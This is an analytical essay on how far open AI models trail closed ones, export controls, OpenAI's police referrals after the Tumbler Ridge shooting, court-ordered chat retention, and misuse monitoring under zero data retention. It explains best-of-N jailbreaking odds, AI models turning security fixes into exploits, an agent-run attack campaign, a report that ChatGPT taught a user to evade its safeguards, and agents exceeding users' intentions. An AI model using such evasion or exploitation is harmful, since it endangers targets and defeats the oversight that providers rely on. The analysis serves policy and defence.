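| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026, public questions | Various | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026, private questions | Various | 8–10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 |
| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking | Broadly as in July |

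Comparing estimates from the same source is safest. AISI's estimate of the gap shrank and then held steady, while Epoch AI's grew by a month. Barry's figure is at the upper end of AISI's range, but he used a different index, so his figure doesn't show that the gap grew between July and October.

*How far behind are open models* finds that the gap has been growing since January 2025, when it was at its smallest after the release of the Chinese open model DeepSeek R1. The difference between scores on public and private questions suggests that open developers train towards the public tests or fail to filter the answers out of their data. If so, published scores make the gap look smaller than it is. Private tests may make it look larger than it is, because the people who run them often keep their questions secret by using hosting companies with zero data retention, and these hosts may run an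 open model slightly worse than its developer would.

I think the gap in hacking has been fairly stable through 2026, at between four and seven months. The difference in ability that this gap represents has probably grown.

### What a gap in months leaves out

Most of these estimates measure how long ago closed models were as good as today's best open model. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 matched several of its scores in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. Defenders need to know how long an open model will take to match today's best closed model, which nobody can measure until it happens. If the recent gap holds, an open equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, would arrive between March and June 2027. But the gap could be longer for an unusually large advance.

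Measuring the lag in months can also understate the gap in capability, because when progress at the frontier is fast, an open model can be only a few months behind and still be much weaker. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, the same as a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model at the time scored 60.

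It is also not obvious when an open model has caught up. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April, and Kimi K3 completed it about three months later. But Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models succeeded six and seven times. One success in ten may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly without being noticed, but it may not be enough against a company that would notice the first failure.

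Months are still the right unit for planning repairs, since repairs take time too, but they are a poor measure of danger. A criminal needs only a model good enough for the job, and open models can become more dangerous every month even if they stay the same number of months behind the best models.

### Why capabilities spread

Computing gets cheaper, and better algorithms achieve the same result with less of it. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the price of using a model, measured per token at equal performance, fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. The cost of training a model may not fall at the same rate, but cheaper computing and better algorithms lower it too.

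Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, lets a developer copy a skill without discovering how that model acquired it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 was good in general but weak at building exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so any data copied from its models would contain few answers to them.

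If that is right, filters on a closed model also slow the spread of its most dangerous skills. The explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it, and the accusation is unproven. Kimi K3.1 Pro also shows that weakness in hacking can be temporary. A developer can teach the skill directly, as Z.ai did by letting GLM-5.3 practise finding vulnerabilities.

Theft would be even faster, because a thief who copies the weights has the whole model at once. Groups without a large data centre might also train a model by pooling computers in many places. At present, though, open release matters most, because it lets a single developer give the capability to everyone with the hardware to run the model.

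### The arithmetic of spread

Suppose that reaching a capability costs *C* today and that the cost falls by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years it costs *C*/*g*^*t*. An actor with budget *B* can afford it once that equals *B*, which gives

*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*g*).

If the cost is $100 million, the budget is $1 million and *g* is 3, the wait is ln(100)/ln(3), or about 4.2 years. The result depends heavily on *g*, and 3 is only an illustration. If costs halved each year, the wait would be 6.6 years, and if they fell by a factor of four each year, it would be 3.3. The formula assumes that money is the only obstacle, but a small group may also lack skilled people or be unable to buy the chips.

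Open release removes the need to train the model. The actor with $1 million then waits only until somebody with a much larger budget reaches the capability and publishes the weights. If that takes 4 to 7 months, open release cuts the wait from about 50 months to roughly a tenth of that. An actor with $10,000 would have waited 8.4 years under the formula, but with open release waits the same 4 to 7 months. Open release therefore saves the most time for the actors with the least money.

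People still have to pay to run an open model. The largest ones need expensive machines, though people can rent them. The delay is longer for people who want to run a capable model at home. The newest estimate, from Epoch AI in August 2025, is that a single top gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as capable as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. This delay is measured from the best closed models, so it already includes the gap between open and closed models. The real delay may be somewhat longer, because small models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks.

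The estimate is based on general benchmarks from before the hacking advances of 2026, so I would not assume that a home computer will match Mythos Preview within a year. An attacker can avoid the delay on home hardware by renting a server. The delay matters more for privacy, because someone who wants no provider to see their prompts has to accept performance that is perhaps six months to a year out of date.

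### How much time defenders need

AISI treats the gap as time to prepare. Four months is long enough to fix many software flaws, but attackers can learn about a flaw from its fix and exploit it against users who haven't installed the fix.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) studied the patch gap, the time between a fix being published and reaching users. They gave the model GLM-5.3 a set of security fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet shipped. The model worked out the flaws and built attacks on six recent releases for about $1,000 each. Loading a web page could have been enough to let an attacker read a user's files and steal saved passwords. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes. From 21 fixes for which it had no source code, it also built 8 attacks that gave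 full control of a Windows machine.

Working out a software flaw from its fix used to take a specialist, and there were few of them, so users who updated slowly had some protection. Now the safe delay between publishing a fix and installing it is much shorter. Software makers can respond by shipping each fix as soon as they publish it. Users who put off updates for weeks need to install them sooner.

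Some organisations are much better able to do this than others. A large website's security staff could install an urgent fix quickly, or take pages offline until the fix was ready, but a small shop whose website nobody maintains could do neither.

Vaccines take far longer than software fixes. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and a regulator first authorised a fully tested vaccine that December. Those 11 months alone are longer than AISI's gap of 4 to 7 months, and supplying most of the world took at least another year. Nobody can start work on a vaccine for an engineered virus until they know what the virus is. Defenders would therefore have to use any preparation time on general defences, such as spare factories, protective masks and systems for spotting outbreaks, and these take years to build.

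### Preparing for the spread

Restricting access seems to delay a capability's spread by months, so one proposal is to stop trying to prevent the spread permanently and use those months for adaptation, which means making society less vulnerable before the capability arrives. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) aims for a policy between fully open and fully closed. Their later article, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, calls for technical safeguards, preparedness across society and new standards. AISI gives broadly similar advice, repeating the National Cyber Security Centre's call for organisations to get basic security in place and use AI in their own defence.

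Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* gives a hopeful version of the argument about AI takeover. If closed models turn out to be aligned and open ones dangerous, the closed models will have about six months to warn people and help them prepare. Defence should have the advantage afterwards too, according to the post. This depends on the closed models being trustworthy, which the post acknowledges nobody yet knows how to ensure. It also assumes that people can act on the warning within six months.

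Many defenders cannot adapt as quickly as attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, a critic of open release, who points out that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. A hospital may depend on scanners that it cannot update without the manufacturer or replace without a new budget. Papadatos concludes that developers should not openly release dangerous capabilities. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. He is right where defenders can copy the defence quickly, as with a software update, but that doesn't help a hospital that must wait for the manufacturer to update an old scanner.

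Successive releases make the hospital's problem worse. Each new frontier model starts another preparation period before defenders have finished preparing for the last one, and if each model is a bigger jump in ability, they have more to do in the same number of months. Adaptation therefore seems a sound policy for most software, but not enough on its own for hospitals' old equipment or for biology. Where a defence takes years to put in place, society needs either a longer delay or a decision by every capable developer not to release.

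### What export controls can delay

Governments can try to lengthen the delay through export controls, which require a licence to send certain goods or technology abroad. Controls on chips raise *C*, the cost in the formula, for the country they target. With *g* at 3, doubling the cost adds ln(2)/ln(3) years, or about seven and a half months, which would be a useful addition to a gap of four to seven months. If the delayed developer publishes its weights, everyone who would have downloaded them also waits longer.

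Chips are a promising target for restrictions because they are physical and unevenly distributed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Yet China's laboratories have stayed within months of the frontier despite a large shortage of chips. Some chips may also get past American controls. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300s, which those controls cover.

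Chip controls cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. They can limit how many copies a country's users run at once, but a single attack may need only a few. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

Controls on closed models can shut out defenders as well as attackers. Khawam recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide. Attackers lost access, but so did American and foreign defenders who might have used the time to prepare. A more selective order would require providers to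 verify who their users are, which would reduce those users' privacy somewhat.

China could also slow the spread by restricting its own developers, because the strongest open models in AISI's tests are Chinese. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported in July that Beijing was considering export limits on AI that would include open-weight models. Such limits could not hold back models whose weights are already public.

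An essay in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that denying rivals access keeps the United States ahead. Restricting access may not preserve a lasting lead, but it can still give defenders a few more months. Whether that delay justifies the drawbacks of the restrictions depends on whether anyone uses the time to make repairs.

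## OpenAI's stored conversations

A company that hosts a model can spot misuse only by examining what people type, and it usually keeps those conversations for a while. OpenAI examines and keeps the conversations of hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users. After a mass shooting in Canada, officials and bereaved families demanded to know why the company had not told the police about an account that had alarmed its staff. In a copyright case in New York, a court made OpenAI keep conversations that users had deleted, and later ordered it to give 20 million conversations to its opponents.

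### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, and then shot herself. The dead included five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, as The Canadian Press reported in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 people were injured.

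OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the attacker's account in June 2025 over chats describing gun violence. Staff debated whether to contact Canadian police, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026). The company banned the account without reporting it to police. The attacker opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public.

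OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister 16 days after the attack (O'Leary, 2026). Reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning", which was the company's threshold for going to the police.

The word "imminent" in the rule may be why she was not reported. The attack came eight months later, so unless she was planning something sooner, a reviewer who applied the rule correctly in June 2025 would not have reported her. Under such a rule, reviewers would report someone who writes that he is leaving for the school now, but not someone who broods for months.

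It is uncertain whether a report would have saved anyone. British Columbia claims in a lawsuit that one phone call to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police could have prevented the killings. But TechCrunch reports that local police already knew the attacker was unstable, because they had gone to her family's home after she started a fire while on drugs. She had also made a game that simulated a mall shooting and posted about guns on Reddit. Officers might have done little with one more warning sign, or taken it more seriously because they knew her.

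### From automated flag to police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how a conversation can reach the police. Software first checks the conversation using blocklists, programs trained to categorise text, and AI models that reason about what a user means. A trained employee then reads any flagged exchange, along with the surrounding conversation and the account's past behaviour. The employee can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on. Users can appeal against a ban.

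OpenAI investigates a limited number of cases more deeply. Staff rate the danger against set criteria and consult mental health and behavioural experts about difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people. It tells only the user about most bans, even those for violence. The Tumbler Ridge account had met the standard for a ban but not the higher standard for a police referral.

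OpenAI has since loosened the higher standard. Under the current criteria, it can report a user who has not mentioned a target, a weapon or a date, and O'Leary writes that the company would now report the account it banned in June 2025. She says some of the changes were made several months before her letter, so not all of them were a response to the shooting. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, regular reviews of how sensitive its automated systems are, and better detection of banned users who come back.

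OpenAI's policy still includes the word "imminent". If the company would now report an account eight months before an attack, it must be reading that word quite loosely, and outsiders cannot tell how loosely. Its promise to catch returning users also affects privacy, because it cannot recognise people it has banned without keeping some identifying information about them.

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI made over 200 police referrals. It gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say which countries were involved or how many referrals led to arrests (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so this is about one referral per million users, or fewer. That rate suggests the threshold is still high, but it does not show whether OpenAI is reporting the right people. The company has promised a fuller safety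 report in early 2027.

A Florida case is good evidence that referrals can protect someone. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), relaying USA Today, describes a 25-year-old financial analyst who began confiding in ChatGPT about a break-up in March 2026. His messages turned into threats to rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI told the FBI, and in May federal agents gave the county sheriff two months of his messages. When officers checked on the woman, she had screenshots of threats he had sent her directly. He pleaded guilty to three felony charges in August and received eight years' probation.

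Even here, the chats were not reliable. The man told ChatGPT that he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, but his lawyer later said he owned no guns (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*). The woman's screenshots were much better evidence, and the police would not have had them without the referral.

A Brazilian case is less clear. Rijo writes that information from OpenAI led to the arrest of a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag. His lawyer says he is not guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies. The Florida police also saw only the user's messages. The replies could show that a user was writing fiction, or that the chatbot had encouraged him, so leaving them out can hurt a defendant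 and protect the company.

### Why most alarms are false

Mass attackers are very rare, which makes them hard to find even with an excellent detector. In an invented example, a service has 100 million users, 100 of whom will carry out an attack. Its detector flags 90% of the attackers and 0.1% of everyone else, which comes to 90 attackers and about 100,000 false alarms.

In general, if a share *a* of users are attackers, the detector catches a share *s* of them, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, then the share of alarms that are correct is

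*sa* / (*sa* + *f*(1 − *a*)).

Here *a* is one in a million, *s* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.001, so about 0.09% of alarms are correct, or one in 1,100. Catching all 100 attackers would hardly change that share. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one innocent user in 1.1 million, instead of one in a thousand.

People can filter the alarms, but at 15 minutes each, reviewing 100,000 conversations would take 25,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for more than 12 people. Real reviewers seem to be short of time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material.

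The reviewers also need a threshold for forwarding cases. Suppose that with a lenient threshold they forward 80% of the attackers and 1% of the false alarms, and with a strict one they forward 50% of the attackers and 0.05% of the false alarms.

| Invented example | Attackers identified | Attackers missed | Innocent people identified | Share who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 90 | 10 | 100,000 | 0.09% |
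| Lenient review, then police | 72 | 28 | 1,000 | 6.7% |
| Strict review, then police | 45 | 55 | 50 | 47% |

Moving from the strict threshold to the lenient one means reporting 27 more attackers to the police, along with 950 more innocent people, or about 35 for each attacker. Many people would accept 35 unnecessary police visits to prevent a shooting like the one in Tumbler Ridge. Fewer would accept them if the visits often led to weeks of detention, or if armed officers frightened people in a mental health crisis. The right threshold therefore depends partly on how the police respond to a report, which the AI company doesn't control.

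Under either threshold, strangers would read the conversations of 100,000 innocent people, most of whom might never find out. They would include novelists, worried parents, people asking about the news, and people with violent thoughts they will never act on. If the detector made this many mistakes every month, it would raise 1.2 million false alarms a year.

The example exaggerates the waste by counting everyone who is not a mass attacker as a mistake. A reviewer may find a stalker, as in Florida, or someone who is suicidal and needs help. The example also assumes, in the detector's favor, that nearly all attackers reveal themselves in their chats.

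Better AI should reduce the false alarms, because a model that understands a joke or a short story will flag fewer of them. OpenAI also says that some dangers become clear only from a pattern across several conversations, and a company can look for such patterns only if it keeps old conversations. Better detection could therefore mean that people read fewer of innocent users' chats while the company stores more of them for longer.

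### Lawsuits and a Canadian bill

Victims and their families sued OpenAI in California. In September 2026 the company asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that they should be tried in British Columbia. The province then filed its own suit in San Francisco on 21 September, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026). The suit alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the RCMP and that the company's leaders overruled them. No court has tested that allegation. If it is true, the detector and the reviewers worked as intended, and the failure was the leaders' decision not to tell the RCMP.

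OpenAI also faces questions in the United States beyond this shooting. ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026) reported in June that several states had subpoenaed the company in an investigation of user safety.

Canada's federal government introduced a wider online safety bill, C-34, in June. The bill would require a chatbot to interrupt a conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service with a human available. It would not require the company to call the police. Companies would have to disclose their criteria, "if any", for reporting to the police, and how many reports they make.

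The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* says a new regulator would issue guidelines on when to notify the RCMP. The guidelines could set a lower threshold than OpenAI's. The bill's disclosure rule covers any content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk of death or serious injury, even if the danger is not imminent. The summary also says the bill would not make companies proactively monitor all harmful content.

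British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). Geist told the parliamentary committee he was concerned that the bill leaves many issues to later regulation (*Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, 2026). Police referrals are one example, since the guidelines will matter more than the bill itself. The bill was still awaiting amendments in early December (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026).

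Publishing the number of referrals would be an improvement, but it would not show whether the threshold was right. A company could make 1,000 referrals because it had found many dangerous people or because it was afraid of being sued. The public would also need to know how many referrals the police found justified and what happened to the people named in the rest.

### The chats that OpenAI could not delete

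The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had trained models on its articles without permission. Other publishers and authors brought similar suits, and a federal court in Manhattan handled the cases together. The publishers wanted users' conversations as evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduced their work. They complained that evidence was lost whenever OpenAI deleted a chat, which it normally did within 30 days of a user's request.

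On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the company's objection on 26 June. The order covered the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and most businesses that built products on OpenAI's models. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, the education version, or business customers with zero data retention.

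OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved two weeks later. The company still had to keep the chats it had already set aside and to continue preserving chats from certain accounts the publishers had identified. So someone who deleted a conversation that summer could not be sure it was gone, even after the order ended.

The parties then argued over which conversations OpenAI had to hand over. The publishers had asked for 120 million, and OpenAI had proposed a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI later wanted to search the sample and produce only the relevant conversations, saying that more than 99.99% had nothing to do with the case. By that estimate, fewer than 2,000 were relevant. On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed, and Stein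 upheld her order on 5 January 2026.

The publishers had a reasonable case for wanting the irrelevant conversations too, because they can't learn how often ChatGPT copies articles without knowing how many conversations contain no copying. The judges also thought removing names and restricting who could see the sample would protect users well enough. Stein added that users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose telephone calls the police secretly record.

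Removing names does not always make a conversation anonymous, because people describe their jobs, towns and illnesses. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million search queries online with numbers in place of users' names, and reporters from The New York Times soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. The risk is smaller with the ChatGPT sample because the court allows only a limited group to see the conversations, although a chat often reveals far more than a search does.

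The exemption for customers with zero data retention matters for privacy because a court can override a company's promise to delete conversations but cannot make it hand over ones it never stored. Ordinary users had only a promise to delete. But if OpenAI had stored no conversations, reviewers could not have looked back through the Tumbler Ridge account's history when the software flagged it.

### Who else can get the records

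Records that OpenAI keeps in order to warn the police are also useful to people with other purposes. The publishers wanted chats for a copyright dispute, and the people whose chats they obtained had done nothing to involve themselves in it. Police can seek records for crimes unrelated to the danger that made a company keep them. IT之家 notes that prosecutors and others have already used ChatGPT logs as evidence in many cases, although it was still uncommon for OpenAI to alert the authorities unprompted.

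OpenAI has considerable power over who sees the records unless a court intervenes. It gave information about the Tumbler Ridge attacker to the RCMP after the shooting but refused to give her chats to the provincial government, Weichel reports. British Columbia's privacy commissioner also asked for information about her interactions with ChatGPT. The commissioner opened an investigation in June 2026 and in September ordered OpenAI to produce documents, and the company challenged the order in court, according to The Canadian Press.

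OpenAI's resistance could protect users from officials who ask for too much, but it could also protect OpenAI, because the chats may contain evidence against it. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that an American journalist has revealed some of the chats, which show that ChatGPT taught the attacker how to get around its safeguards. The company had similarly mixed motives in New York, where keeping users' chats private would also have kept evidence from the publishers. Users cannot assume that OpenAI will defend their privacy as firmly when its own interests are not at stake.

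Stored conversations can be stolen as well as obtained by court order. Chats can reveal a user's affairs, illnesses and business plans, so a stolen collection would be useful for blackmail and fraud. Conversations can also be exposed by accident. In March 2023, a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. As AI models that can hack spread, a large store becomes harder to defend, and a single break-in exposes more the longer a company keeps conversations.

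### Should companies have to report threats?

The best argument for a legal duty is that the potential victim usually has no other protection. The woman in Florida knew that her former boyfriend was harassing her, but she could not see what he was telling ChatGPT. Therapists already have such a duty in some places. In *Tarasoff* (1976), the Supreme Court of California held that when a therapist learns that a patient seriously threatens someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. Supporters can fairly argue that a company that reads a similar threat should not be free to ignore it.

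A legal rule would also leave less to the company's discretion. Managers have reasons to avoid reporting that are unrelated to how dangerous a user is, such as bad publicity and angry customers. If British Columbia's account is right, a duty to report would have prevented OpenAI's leaders from overruling their staff.

The comparison with therapists has limits. A therapist knows the patient and can ask what he meant before deciding whether to warn anyone, while an AI company's reviewer sees text from a stranger who may be lying, joking or writing a story. The company also examines far more people than any therapist does, so even a small error rate produces many false reports.

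Fines could make that problem worse. An Epoch Times article, *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, objects that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue would give companies strong reasons to be cautious, and would turn them into intermediaries between users and the police. The objection is weaker against the present bill, which does not require companies to report to the police, than it would be against a law that did. If a company were fined heavily for missing an attacker but not for reporting an innocent person, it would choose the lenient threshold or an even looser one.

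A duty to scan conversations could raise constitutional problems too. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages. That right protects people from the state, and a company that searches everyone's conversations because the law requires it is acting much more like the police than one that decides for itself to report a threat.

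Privacy advocates also argue that monitoring discourages honest conversation. Al-Sibai reported for Futurism that many people reacted angrily when OpenAI disclosed that it might report users to the police. Their anger doesn't show that users stopped confiding in ChatGPT, but even a modest loss of candor could be harmful. Someone frightened by his own violent thoughts may be helped by talking about them, and a chatbot cannot direct him to a crisis service if he never mentions them.

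Others may move to a model that nobody monitors. People who plan carefully are probably the most likely to leave, while people who are upset or confused stay. If half the attackers in the invented example left, the detector would find 45 instead of 90 and still raise about 100,000 false alarms. The Tumbler Ridge attacker instead returned to ChatGPT after her ban. But switching gets easier as the models that people can run at home improve, so monitoring may catch fewer of the most careful attackers each year.

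A narrower duty would avoid some of these problems. The law could require a report only when trained reviewers have already read a conversation and concluded that the user poses a serious threat to someone. Companies would not have to scan anything more, and the rule would cover what British Columbia alleges happened in June 2025. But it would apply only to companies that review conversations, so a company could avoid the duty by employing fewer reviewers or by leaving the records with its customers.

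## Misuse monitoring when customers hold the records

By June 2026, approved business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could get zero data retention (ZDR), meaning the provider kept none of their prompts or answers. On 9 June Anthropic stopped offering ZDR for its strongest models and required 30 days' retention instead. Many customers objected. By late November both companies had begun offering a system in which the customer stores the conversations and the AI company's software searches them for misuse.

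ZDR has always allowed automated checks for misuse. Software screens each request as it arrives, without retaining it afterward. OpenAI promises ZDR customers that its "personnel" cannot review their content, and *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a guide to such terms from the consultancy Convective, stresses that this promise is about people. Automated systems still process everything. The argument in 2026 was over whether those systems could continue to run without retaining requests.

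### Why Anthropic wanted 30 days

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* applies the rule to Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two share one underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, particularly for hacking and biology. Nothing changed for people with consumer accounts, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. The rule affected organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), whether they bought Claude directly or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

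Anthropic's reason was that some attacks can be detected only by looking at many requests together. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will get past the filters. If each version has an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who sends 300 has a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of at least one success. A filter that keeps no record of earlier requests treats the 300th attempt like the first, but one that keeps a record could stop the attacker after ten refusals.

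That attack is a weak reason to store conversations, since a provider could count each account's blocked requests without keeping any text. The case for keeping text is stronger when every request looks innocent. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* relays an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then asks in a later conversation about remote access or which security tools could detect it. A defender might ask either question, but together they may point to a planned break-in. A count of blocked requests would miss it because the filters had blocked nothing.

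Real attacks can be spread out in this way. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) recounts an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen login details from one session to the next.

Providers need to monitor trustworthy customers too, because thieves steal their accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the attempted misuse the company had seen involved stolen business credentials. A provider is unlikely to spot a thief using a bank's account unless it knows how the bank normally uses it.

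Anthropic promised that by default none of its staff could read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation through a controlled process, for instance after the automated system flagged it, and a log they could not alter would record every access. Eligible customers could add their own encryption keys and see the access records. Anthropic would delete the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required keeping it. Flagged material could stay for up to two years under Anthropic's general policy, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

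### Why regulated firms objected

In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that customers used to ZDR would dislike the rule and that the company might lose business, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar one.

Most of the businesses Anthropic consulted agreed that retention helped security, but many could not easily allow it. A firm that lets a new company hold its data may have to notify all its customers and rewrite contracts. Some firms must also follow rules on who may read certain documents, such as privileged legal material, non-public information and reports on drug safety. Anthropic's reviewers lack the training and clearance that the firms' own staff have to read these documents, however carefully Anthropic logs what its reviewers open.

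The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, lets companies use outside firms to store personal data under suitable contracts. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* therefore overstates the problem when it reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data breaches the GDPR. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* is more accurate when it calls retention by the provider "awkward to sign off" under the GDPR and the rules for health and financial records.

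The rule, which Anthropic adopted for safety, also made it harder for outsiders to find out what its model could do. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a benchmark with private questions, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the questions for 30 days. A secret test loses its value if the questions leak to people who train models.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

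OpenAI offered an alternative on 19 August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The company agreed with Anthropic that some dangers appear only across several interactions, but said it could look for them and still offer ZDR. It began introducing its system for doing this, Private Safety Processing, to customers in phases on 22 September. Early testers included Microsoft and the data company Databricks, according to The Next Web.

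Convective describes the process, drawing on OpenAI's implementation guide. A safety classifier, a program that sorts content by risk, examines each interaction. If the classifier flags an interaction for further checks, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not set its storage to delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index showing where the record is, but no copy of it.

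Automated systems then look for patterns across related interactions. If they find one, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI learns only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. The customer investigates with its own records and may choose to share some with OpenAI, for instance to appeal.

Keeping only some records protects privacy but makes some patterns harder to find. Suppose the classifier flags none of the steps in an attack, so the system stores each request only if the sampling rule selects it. The system needs at least two of the requests to detect a connection. At a 10% sampling rate, an invented figure, it would store at least two requests from a 20-step attack about 61% of the time, and from a 100-step attack almost always. At a 1% rate, the chance for the 100-step attack falls to 26%. Even if the system stores two requests,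 they might be the least revealing ones.

In OpenAI's general scheme for customer-held encryption keys, OpenAI generates a key that encrypts the data, and the customer's system holds a master key. Once a customer turns this on for Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt a stored record.

Even under ZDR, OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and people review them, because American law requires companies to report such material. OpenAI also reserves the right, after written notice, to make a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer. It can then move the customer to Private Retention, which keeps encrypted records on OpenAI's servers but excludes them from human review unless the law requires it. If OpenAI reasonably needs to investigate or prevent a severe danger, it can impose Safety Retention, which allows its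 staff to read conversations that classifiers have flagged. Some features, including uploaded files and fine-tuning, are not eligible for ZDR.

OpenAI published the technical paper it had promised for September, and its developer documentation refers readers to the paper's first appendix for more about Private Retention. The paper is the company's own account, so it can explain the design but cannot confirm that OpenAI's servers follow it.

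### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's change of policy was reported a day after OpenAI's preview, and on 1 September the company announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Anthropic says it developed the system with more than 100 customers, including the security chiefs of the largest US banks. It is unlikely to have done that in two weeks, so the work probably began before OpenAI's preview, though the preview may have hurried the announcement. A public beta followed in late November, as Bonifacic reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026).

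The customer keeps prompts and answers in its own cloud storage and can encrypt them with its own keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of this traffic for stolen credentials and for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also looks for agents that exceed their users' intentions, for example by breaking into an internal database. When it finds something, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or answers, and the customer's security staff take over.

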